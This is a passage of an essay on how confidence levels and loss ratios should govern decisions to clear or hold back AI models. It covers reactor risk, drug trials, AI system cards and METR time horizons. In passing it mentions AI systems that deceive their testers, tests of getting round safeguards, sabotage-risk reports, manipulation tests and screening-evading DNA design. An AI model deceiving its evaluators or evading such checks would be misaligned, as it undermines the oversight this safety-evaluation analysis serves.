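Nuclear regulators have faced both problems. Around 1970 they needed to know how often a reactor would fail to shut down when it should. Wellock reports that the manufacturer General Electric put the chance below 1 in 400 trillion, while government staff put it at 1 in 1,000. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave answers between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. The staff then set an informal goal of 1 in a million for major accidents and 1 in 10 million for any single scenario. Confirming such low rates would have taken generations of operating experience.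 The first full study of reactor risk, published in 1975, had so many flaws that regulators partly rejected it four years later, but it had identified the kind of weaknesses that led to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Estimating the risk was therefore useful even before the totals could be trusted. AI developers could learn from the same exercise, but they start with less information. Reactor analysts had failure records for valves and pumps, while there is little comparable data on AI systems that deceive their testers or on terrorists who use AI to build weapons.

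Defenders of risk thresholds reply that capability thresholds, which most developers rely on, also require a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. One such threshold is a model being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people a year try to make such a weapon, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and each success kills 10,000 people on average. That is 100 expected deaths a year. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected toll rises to 1,000. A developer that sets its capability threshold just above this model's ability has accepted 900 extra expected deaths a year, even if no one calculated the figure.

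This reply shows that developers can't avoid deciding how much risk to accept, but it doesn't improve the estimates of that risk. Capability thresholds still have a practical advantage, because testers can check what a model can do more easily than they can estimate how many people it will kill. Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk and capability thresholds. Companies would first choose a tolerable level of risk. They would then model how AI could lead to harm, to find the abilities at which the risk would exceed that level and the safeguards that would bring it back down. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on the resulting capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, companies would consider them in those decisions without being bound by them. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators have more right than companies to set the limit on risk.

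That seems a sensible division of labour, though a rough estimate can sometimes support a firm decision. If every credible estimate is far above the limit, the decision is the same whichever one is used. The objection is strongest when estimates fall on both sides of the limit, as they do for human extinction, which some researchers consider likely and others dismiss. With an official limit, people would then mostly argue about whose estimate to use.

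Even with good data, a limit on risk has to come with a confidence level before it can settle a decision. Suppose a regulator allows the release of a model only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get round its safeguards succeed. Testers make 4,000 independent attempts, and none succeeds. The model passes at 95 percent confidence, where the upper bound on the success rate is 0.75 in 1,000, but not at 99 percent, where the bound is 1.15 in 1,000. A company that may choose its own confidence level can therefore choose whether its model passes. Mantel and Bryan avoided this problem in 1961 by stating both numbers, a risk of 1 in 100 million and an assurance of 99 percent.

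## Can the right confidence level be worked out from the costs of error?

Instead of using a conventional confidence level, a regulator can start from the harm each kind of error does. Clearing a dangerous AI model may lead to deaths, while holding back a safe one costs money and delays any benefits. If clearing a dangerous model is much worse, the test should make that error much rarer. In 1933, Neyman and Pearson left this balance to the investigator but gave no way to turn the harm into a number.

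Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, defined the "error of the first kind" as whichever error is more important to avoid, and chose the tested hypothesis so that wrongly rejecting it would be that error. In his example, researchers expose mice to a chemical meant for food or cosmetics and count the cancers. The manufacturer may most want to avoid a false finding that the chemical causes cancer, and so tests the hypothesis that it is harmless. A prospective customer tests the hypothesis that it causes cancer, and wants only a very small chance of wrongly rejecting that hypothesis. A small experiment may reject neither hypothesis, in which case the manufacturer keeps selling the chemical and the customer keeps avoiding it, even though both have applied the theory correctly to the same data.

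Neyman also argued that an error rate is meaningful even when people don't repeat the same test, answering a common argument for a single level. Researchers can study unrelated questions at different levels, and their overall rate of first-kind errors will still be close to the average of the levels they chose. But he thought a level could be too low. A test at the 1 percent level might have only a 2 percent chance of detecting a large departure from the tested hypothesis, which would make the experiment "not worth performing". One of his remedies was to raise the level.

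### Must scientists weigh the costs themselves?

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that nobody can do science without weighing the harm a mistake could do. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists must decide when it is strong enough to accept one, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want far more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms. He also quoted a textbook's statement that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels of 5, 1 and 0.3 percent.

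Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children. If the laboratory simply accepts or rejects the batch, it will serve one of them badly. Even applying the strictest standard would deny the vet a vaccine that is safe enough for the monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability that the vaccine is safe and let each user decide. He thought this even more important for laws of nature, which bear on countless decisions with different stakes.

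Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 90 percent, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, and so must have judged the evidence for that hypothesis to be good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and that it did not look much like real science, where Maxwell's equations appear in textbooks without a probability attached.

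The philosopher Heather Douglas later argued that researchers make value judgements at several stages before they report anything, including when they describe their evidence (summarised in Ohnesorge 2020, *The Limits of Conventional Justification*). For example, a pathologist who is unsure whether a growth is a tumour has to count it one way or the other, and the reported probability will depend on that choice. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but revives its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. One of her examples, which Ohnesorge describes, is the UN climate panel's confidence scale, whose steps she thinks are too coarse to convey the risk of error properly.

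Jeffrey still has defenders. Gregor Betz, whom Ohnesorge also discusses, thinks scientists can hedge their claims until almost no one could reasonably doubt them. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, argues that Douglas and others have not refuted Jeffrey. The survey *Inductive Risk* replies that scientists must manage the risk of error somehow and cannot do so using scientific values alone.

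The dispute matters less for a decision about releasing an AI model than it does for science in general. Someone has to release the model or hold it back, so someone has to weigh the costs of error, and Jeffrey only moves that task from the tester to the person who decides. This is a good arrangement when the tester works for the developer, but testers must then report how strong the evidence is, because "passed at 95 percent confidence" already includes someone's judgment about how to weigh the two errors. Neyman and Pearson left room for this separation. In *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates*, Mayo (2018), who objects to reading their tests as mere rules for action, quotes their remark that once other values enter, the problem is no longer "the simple one of discriminating between hypotheses".

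### A rule for clearing a system

Jeffrey showed how to combine probabilities with how good or bad the outcomes would be, using the example of someone who wants to skate on a frozen lake. The odds are 4 to 1 that the ice will hold. If a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good, the person should skate. If it would be more than four times as bad, the person should stay off the ice.

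The same comparison works for an AI system. Let P be the probability that it is dangerous, given all the evidence. Clearing it has an expected cost of P times the cost of a missed danger. Holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − P times the cost of a false alarm. Clearing is the better choice only if

P × cost of a missed danger ≤ (1 − P) × cost of a false alarm.

The loss ratio, L, is the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a false alarm. Rearranging gives

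P / (1 − P) ≤ 1/L, or equivalently P ≤ 1/(1 + L).

The left side of the first version is the posterior odds of danger. Someone who clears a system with a 5 percent probability of danger is therefore acting as if a missed danger were at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad, the probability has to be below about 0.1 percent to justify clearing the system.

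The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the rule can also state how strong the evidence must be:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds).

Kaur derives this formula and uses it to work out how large a test of an AI model should be. The formula's reciprocal is easier to interpret. It is how many times more probable the evidence must be if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. The last three columns of the table give this number for three different probabilities, before the test, that the system is dangerous.

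| Loss ratio (L) | Highest acceptable probability of danger | Evidence needed, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 19 | 5% | 19 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 11 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 111 | 10 |

Where the number is below 1, the regulator could clear the system without testing it, and would need evidence of danger to do otherwise.

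The run of 300 harmless answers, which passed at the 5 percent level, was about 15 times more probable for the safe model than for the dangerous one. By the table, that is enough to clear the model at L = 100 if the probability of danger was 10 percent beforehand. If it was 50 percent, the run isn't enough even at L = 19, because the model still has a 6 percent probability of being dangerous.

### Why the rule does not give a significance level

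The 5 percent that goes with L = 19 is the probability that this system is dangerous, given its results. It differs from the usual 5 percent, which is a significance level, the chance that a dangerous system would pass. The same loss ratio leads to different significance levels depending on the prior odds and the amount of data.

Suppose testers give each system a single score for dangerous ability. Scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for safe systems and 3 for dangerous ones. Half of all systems are dangerous, so the prior odds are even. For a score x, the likelihood ratio is the height of the dangerous systems' bell curve at x divided by the height of the safe systems' curve, which simplifies to e^(3x − 4.5). The rule then clears a system if

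x ≤ 1.5 − ln(L)/3.

When L = 1, the cutoff is 1.5, halfway between the averages. A dangerous system scores below it 6.7 percent of the time, and a safe one scores above it equally often. When L = 100, the cutoff falls to just under 0. The testers then miss only 0.12 percent of dangerous systems, but they hold back 51 percent of safe ones.

Suppose they run the test four times and average the scores. This halves the spread due to chance, which is equivalent to moving the averages to 0 and 6 while keeping the standard deviation at 1. The table compares the rule with a fixed 5 percent level, a cutoff that always lets through 5 percent of dangerous systems.

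| Rule | Missed dangers, one test | False alarms, one test | Missed dangers, four tests | False alarms, four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| L = 19 | 0.65% | 30% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| L = 100 | 0.12% | 51% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Fixed 5% level | 5% | 8.8% | 5% | 0.0007% |

With one test, the best significance level is 0.65 percent when L = 19. The conventional 5 percent is best when L is about 1.5, which means treating the two errors as almost equally bad.

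A regulator who believes that L = 100 would do much worse using the 5 percent level than following the rule. If a false alarm is a loss of one unit and a missed danger is a loss of 100, the average loss per system is 2.5 units at the 5 percent level and 0.32 under the rule. Holding back every system without testing any would give an average loss of only 0.5.

More data make the fixed level harder to defend. Under the rule, the extra information reduces both errors, and the average cost at L = 100 falls to about 0.01. Under the fixed level, it all goes to reducing false alarms, the less costly error, and the average cost stays at 2.5. With four tests, a system can score 4.3 and still pass at the 5 percent level, although dangerous systems are thousands of times more likely than safe ones to get that score. That cutoff makes sense only if a false alarm is about 3,400 times as costly as a missed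 danger. The testers started with a level that suited L = 1.5, and since then they have collected more data, but the costs of the errors have not changed.

A fixed confidence level is more reasonable when testers use the extra data to support a stronger claim, such as a smaller upper bound on the failure rate. But they would still have to decide whether 95 percent confidence was enough for that claim.

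### Drug trials

The most developed attempt to set significance levels by the consequences of error comes from medicine. Regulators usually require a new drug to beat its comparison at a one-sided level of 2.5 percent, which is half the conventional 5 percent because that figure covers both directions. This limits how often useless drugs pass, but the same level applies to mild and fatal illnesses.

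In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Vahid Montazerhodjat and Andrew Lo (2015) looked for the significance level, the accepted chance of approving an ineffective drug, that would minimise expected harm. They weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, using a 2010 study of how heavily each disease burdens Americans. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, the best level was 27.9 percent, about eleven times the standard 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the standard level was too lenient. In a later version of the analysis with the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) stress that the choice of patients, sample size and length of follow-up also affects the balance between the two errors.

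A level of 27.9 percent means approving more than a quarter of the useless drugs that reach a trial, but it also means rejecting fewer good ones. If a trial has 80 percent power at the 2.5 percent level, relaxing the level to 27.9 percent raises the power to about 99 percent, so the chance of rejecting a good drug falls from 20 percent to about 1 percent. If the drug also has an even chance of working, the loss-ratio rule implies that the 2.5 percent level suits someone who thinks approving a useless drug is about five times as bad as rejecting a good one. Someone who thinks rejecting a good drug is about ten times as bad as approving a useless one should prefer the 27.9 percent level. That view is easy to understand when patients will probably die within a year or so.

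In *Clinical trial study design* (2017), Lo told Outsourcing-Pharma that the false positive rate should be "much higher" than 2.5 or 5 percent for some hard-to-treat cancers with no current therapies. He expected this to encourage companies to develop more treatments. He also thought the method would let everyone affected have a say in the costs. The method would give stricter levels where an error does more harm than a delay, as it did for prostate cancer.

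Regulators have since done more to account for prior odds than for the costs of error. In January 2026 the FDA published a nonbinding draft of *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how companies can use Bayesian methods for a trial's main conclusion. Its longest section is about choosing priors. The makers of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, had already used Bayesian methods to combine the results of their final trial with those of an earlier one, and the FDA approved the treatment in 2022.

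But the first approach the draft gives for setting a trial's success criteria is "Calibration to Type I Error Rate", which means choosing the required posterior probability so that useless drugs still pass no more often than a stated rate. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a comment on a statistics blog, said this "does not sound encouraging". A company using this approach can draw on more information than before, but someone still has to choose the false-positive rate and can fall back on the conventional one.

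### What if people disagree about the costs?

The rule is hard to apply because nobody knows L. It is hard to put a price on a death, and harder to price the harm from a dangerous AI system, which might be anything from a nuisance to a catastrophe. The prior odds are just as open to dispute. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) defends the FDA's description of a prior as information from before the study, noting that researchers already use such information to decide how many patients a conventional trial needs. That defence is good when earlier trials exist, but for a new kind of AI system there may be little to go on except opinion.

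Disagreement about L matters less when the evidence is strong. Suppose one regulator in the example thinks L is 10 and another thinks it is 1,000. With one test, the first would hold back 23 percent of safe systems and the second 79 percent. With four tests, the figures are 0.4 and 3.2 percent, so the regulators would agree about nearly every safe system. The cutoff depends only on L multiplied by the prior odds of danger. Someone whose prior odds are a tenth of a colleague's, but whose L is ten times as high, would therefore make the same decisions.

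The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a method that needs a value for L but no prior. It chooses the rule with the lowest worst-case expected cost, known as the minimax rule. In the single-test example with L = 100, this rule holds back 37 percent of safe systems and misses 0.37 percent of dangerous ones, which makes the expected cost the same whether the system is safe or dangerous. Jeffrey called minimax a "counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", because it amounts to assuming the least favorable prior. Here that prior is a 25 percent probability of danger, so the minimax rule is more lenient than the rule for even odds.

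Very large losses cause a different problem. If L is a million, the rule holds back 99.9 percent of safe systems after one test. If a disaster counts as infinitely bad, no finite amount of evidence is enough, and the rule rejects every system that has any chance of being dangerous. Jeffrey noticed the same structure in Pascal's wager, where a large enough prize justifies faith at almost any odds. Rejecting them all may be right if extinction is the only thing at stake. But holding back a safe system could also lead to many deaths, for instance by delaying medical research, and L is then the ratio of two very large losses that can only be guessed.

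Extra options make this less of a problem. Neyman and Pearson allowed a third verdict, to "remain in doubt", and a regulator can usually order more tests or permit a limited release. If a false alarm means only another month of testing, it does little harm and L should be high. Holding back 51 percent of safe systems would then be tolerable, because four tests would clear almost all of them.

### The case for a fixed convention

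The more serious danger is that someone with an interest in the result will choose L. False alarms hurt a developer directly, while other people may suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. In the single-test example, a developer who used L = 1 when the right value was 100 would miss dangerous systems more than fifty times as often. The developer could present this choice as an honest difference of opinion, and no one could use the formula to disprove that.

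Ohnesorge describes how the philosopher Torsten Wilholt ran into this problem with two studies of chemicals used in plastics. Bisphenol A is harmful because it resembles the hormone oestrogen, but companies paid for tests on a strain of rats known to be insensitive to oestrogen. An industry association funded a review of vinyl chloride by the epidemiologist Richard Doll, who left brain cancers out of his calculation of deaths because no independent study had yet confirmed that the chemical caused them. Most people would call these choices biased, but if researchers may weigh errors as they see fit, a company can reply that plastics are useful and that it put more weight on avoiding false alarms.

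Wilholt argues that shared conventions let scientists trust one another's results. No balance between the two errors is uniquely correct, but if everyone keeps to the same one, readers can tell what a result means without knowing its author's values. On this view, researchers are biased when they break the convention in a way that makes their preferred result more likely. The philosopher Isaac Levi had gone further, arguing that anyone who seeks only the truth should hold every hypothesis to the same threshold, whatever the practical consequences. Wilholt replied that scientists want to find many truths and also important ones, so even pure research involves trade-offs.

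Wilholt's defence gives a good reason to have some convention, but it gives less support to the 5 percent level in particular. The bisphenol A tests depended on the choice of rat, and the vinyl chloride review on which deaths to count. Researchers can betray trust in either way and still use a 5 percent level. A company can even exploit the level itself if the tested hypothesis is that its product is harmless, by running a study too small to detect the harm. Ohnesorge adds that conventions can favour industry from the start, and thinks scientists should treat them as provisional and replace them when evidence shows they work badly.

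A regulator could get much of the same protection by fixing the loss ratio instead. Before anyone ran a test, it would publish a value of L for each class of system and the prior odds that testers must use. The significance level would then follow from the amount of data. This is stricter than asking researchers to justify their own level, as Lakens and his colleagues proposed in psychology, because developers, who benefit from a lenient level, would have no say in it. But the regulator would have to defend its choice in public. Setting L = 100 would mean that it would rather hold back 99 safe systems than release one dangerous one, and officials may be more comfortable saying that they used 95 percent confidence.

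## What confidence levels do AI developers, evaluators and regulators use?

AI developers report 95 percent intervals beside many test scores, but they seldom attach a confidence level to a decision about safety, and they don't publish loss ratios. To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, they typically compare an average score with a cutoff and then rely on expert judgement.

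### Cutoffs in a system card

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes tests for two capability thresholds in chemistry and biology. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

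For each automated test, Anthropic defines a score that it would consider notable:

| Test | Threshold it informs | Cutoff | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology planning tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | CB-1 | All 5 criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Met for 1 of 10 |
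| Modelling and designing RNA | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 people | Above |
| Predicting which altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Score of a standard protein model | Above |

Some of these cutoffs make obvious sense, since a model that beats experts or specialised software may be able to replace them. But Anthropic gives no reason for choosing 0.80 over 0.70 or 0.90.

Cutoffs based on people's scores are also uncertain. The 57 people who tried the RNA task came from the leading edge of the American job market in machine learning for biology. If they were a random sample of that market, the 95 percent confidence interval for its 75th percentile would run from about the 36th-lowest to the 50th-lowest of their scores. Anthropic's rule uses the sample's 75th percentile without allowing for this uncertainty.

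The model attempted the RNA task eight times, and the rule compares its mean score with the cutoff. With eight attempts, a 95 percent interval for the mean extends 0.84 standard deviations on either side. Anthropic shows 95 percent intervals for the virology questions, calculated by bootstrapping (drawing many random samples from the results and seeing how much the average varies). But none of its rules requires the whole interval to be below the cutoff before Anthropic can rule out a capability.

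This choice matters more than the printed 95 percent. If a model's true average is exactly at the cutoff, chance will put its measured average below the cutoff about half the time. A tester who clears every model with a measured average below the cutoff will therefore miss about half of the models whose true average is exactly at it, which amounts to using 50 percent confidence. To clear a model at 95 percent confidence after eight attempts, the tester would need a measured average at least 0.67 standard deviations below the cutoff.

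Anthropic can answer that it sets its cutoffs well below the point of real danger. It calls the two CB-2 tests "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, so a model that narrowly exceeds a cutoff may still be far from replacing a specialist. Such a margin can protect against chance as well as a confidence bound can, but only if its size is known, and no one has measured how a score on the RNA task translates into the ability to make a weapon.

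An interval based on one version of a test also leaves out the uncertainty that comes from how the test is built. Anthropic recently rebuilt the virology test to suit newer models. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider the changes meaningful, and both models are far above the experts' 0.221. But a change of that size could determine whether a model near a cutoff passes or fails.

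### Does the estimate or the bound decide?

Mythos 5.1 exceeded the cutoffs on both CB-2 tests, but Anthropic concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Anthropic relied mainly on people who had worked with the model, who found that it rarely produced new ideas, gave overconfident estimates and made errors that only a specialist would catch. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models the top uplift score of 4, meaning help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

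These panels were small. Of the three chemistry experts, two thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third scored it zero. In another exercise, two teams with specialists in plant disease and three teams of general microbiologists used the model to plan defences against an engineered crop disease. The specialist teams did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Even if the specialist teams had ranked first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, so a ranking of five teams could not have shown a difference at the 5 percent level. The exercise is informative about how people use the model, but it can't support a statistical rule-out.

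The difference between an estimate and a bound mattered in a November 2026 dispute over a threshold for automated AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not reach the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly.

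The company would be just under a limit of 2 if the rule used the best estimate, but well over it if the rule used the upper end of the range. The estimate and the limit may not measure the same thing, because Anthropic's limit concerns the growth of AI capabilities and the policy warns that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. Even so, the policy gives no rule for cases where the best estimate is below the limit but the range extends above it.

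Anthropic does publish a 95 percent interval for another measure of progress, an index that combines many benchmarks. In September it put Mythos 5.1 at 161.98 on the index, with an interval from 158.20 to 169.00. To judge whether the model has reached the threshold, Anthropic looks at whether the index is rising faster than before. The threshold is not a number on the index, so the interval cannot show whether the model has reached it.

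OpenAI also organises its tests around thresholds, which it calls High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate groups of tests for each. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both new models, Astra and Sol, Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for "indicators", which are scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. A group of senior staff then weighs these with other evidence.

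Some of OpenAI's newer tests are also small. One tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to OpenAI's description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). If a model made a yes-or-no prediction for each result and got 15 right, a 95 percent interval for its true success rate would run from about 48 to 89 percent, too wide to distinguish guessing from excellent judgement. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which is fair given its size.

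### When a developer cannot rule out a danger

When uncertain, developers have sometimes treated a model as dangerous until they could show otherwise. In 2025 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to release a model under ordinary safeguards only if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports tests that could not rule out a dangerous level of help with weapons, so the company released the model with stronger safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that its ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its safeguards for High capability as a precaution.

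This reverses the usual burden of proof, as reactor regulators do with the 95/95 criterion. The model stays classed as dangerous unless there is strong evidence that it is safe, so a developer gains nothing by running a test too small to detect the danger.

But reactor regulators also specify how strong the proof must be. One developer could consider a capability ruled out when it is 60 percent sure the capability is absent, another could require 99 percent, and both could say that they follow a "cannot rule out" rule. By the loss-ratio rule, the first is treating a missed dangerous capability as at most 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, and the second as up to 99 times as bad.

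The rule is easiest to follow when a false alarm has minor consequences. In September 2026 Anthropic still found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, so it "conservatively treated" the model as having done so. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for vetted users. Such filters also block some harmless work, and Anthropic openly accepts this in cybersecurity, where it chose a wider safety margin while it improves its filters. A false alarm inconveniences some biologists and programmers, but the company can still sell the model.

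A false alarm could have been much more disruptive under Anthropic's original 2023 policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A precautionary rule could then have stopped development because of a danger that might not exist. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower commitments. For example, if it had a model that reached the AI research threshold and was clearly ahead of its competitors, it would delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

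Ruling out that a model had reached the AI research threshold had already become difficult. In a February 2026 note on its policy page, Anthropic wrote that doing so confidently required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but it had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the threshold. This gave outsiders much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required, but did not settle whether the model had crossed it.

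*Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes the 2026 policy as placing less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on the overall level of risk. That makes sense when safeguards are already in place, because the remaining danger depends on how well they work. But it also means that an inconclusive test no longer automatically requires action. In Anthropic's September tests, a version of Mythos 5.1 with its refusals removed scored within the range that the company associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the test, but the model could still be capable of harmful manipulation.

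Google DeepMind has tried to build a safety margin into its tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, uses "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level of ability. Anthropic once had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. In October 2024 it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

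### METR's 50 and 80 percent

METR publishes one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success.

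The 50 percent describes how reliably the model works, whereas a confidence level describes how well METR has measured that reliability. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from about 1 hour to 4.5 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was about 25 minutes.

METR's curve makes the odds of success fall as a power of the task length:

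odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ,

where h is the 50 percent horizon, t is the time a person needs, and k sets how steeply success declines. At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so GPT-5's two horizons imply that k is about 0.8. Extending the same curve gives a 95 percent horizon of under 4 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of about half a minute.

Those last two figures are unreliable, which helps explain why METR stops at 80 percent. Kwa and colleagues chose 50 percent because the estimate at that level is least sensitive to small changes in the data. A 99 percent horizon would depend on very rare failures. If 2 percent of the tasks had faulty instructions or scoring, even a perfect model would appear to fail too often to reach 99 percent on tasks of any length. The 80 percent figure is a compromise for readers who care about more dependable work.

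The success rate that matters for safety depends on who is using the model. An attacker who can recognise a success and try again may need only a low rate. At 20 percent, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. A hospital that lets an AI system act without supervision would need far more than 80 percent. METR's two levels are convenient for tracking progress, but neither separates safe models from dangerous ones.

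The intervals have become very wide as the tasks have become too easy for the models. In February 2026 METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours. It called the measurement extremely noisy because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set. The top of that range is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. Kwa and colleagues had found that horizons doubled about every seven months, so the range covers more than two years of progress. A developer could not have ruled out a 40-hour horizon at 95 percent confidence, although the estimate was well under half that.

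### How error bars reached AI evaluation

For years, AI developers usually reported benchmark results as percentages without error bars. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, argued for standard statistical practice in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). He treated a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set of questions that testers could have asked. The score then has a standard error, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent confidence interval. If a model answers 80 percent of 500 independent questions correctly, the interval is 80 percent plus or minus 3.5 percentage points.

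Miller also showed that the usual formula can fail when a benchmark includes several questions about the same passage, as many do, because a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Accounting for this made the standard error more than three times as large in some popular benchmarks. He also advised testers to compare two models question by question, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in difficulty. These corrections to the width of the error bar are useful, but Miller still used 1.96, the multiplier Fisher printed in 1925, and did not derive it from the consequences of a wrong decision about AI.

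In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova objected to basing confidence intervals for small samples on the central limit theorem (CLT), which explains why averages of large samples follow the normal curve. They showed that these intervals tend to be too narrow, so a nominal 95 percent interval contains the true value less than 95 percent of the time. They recommended methods designed for small samples, including Bayesian ones.

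The problem is worst when a test finds no failures, which is the result safety testers most want. For the run of 300 refusals, the exact upper bound on the failure rate was 0.99 percent. The usual formula instead gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0 percent, which, taken literally, would mean that the model never fails.

Running a model more times on the same tasks reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Anthropic could run Mythos 5.1 thousands of times on its two long virology tasks and learn the model's average score on each almost exactly, but it would still have only two tasks from which to judge the model's ability at others. A narrow 95 percent interval in a system card may therefore show only that testers have precisely measured the model's performance on a small set of questions.

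### What official texts require

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires rigorous evaluations with valid, reproducible results. Developers must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessment and safeguards when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. This margin can serve the same purpose as an upper confidence bound, but the code does not specify how large it must be.

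The US standards institute NIST published voluntary guidance on the subject in two documents in early 2026. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* encourages evaluators to report statistical uncertainty with their results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the broader set of questions they represent. Accuracy on the broader set is harder to estimate and usually has a wider interval, as with the two virology tasks.

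The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has influenced practice mostly through its tools. Inspect, its free testing software, can report a standard error with each score and adjust that error for groups of related questions. *HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau and colleagues at the institute, describes a Bayesian method for combining results from many related tests, including tests with fewer than 20 results each. Such methods make better use of scarce data and can produce an interval at any level the user chooses.

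None of these texts sets a confidence level that a model must meet before release, or derives one from the harm an error would cause. An evaluator who reports 95 percent intervals is following the habits of other sciences. The omission is partly due to timing. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards for AI predate general-purpose models and were designed for narrower systems.

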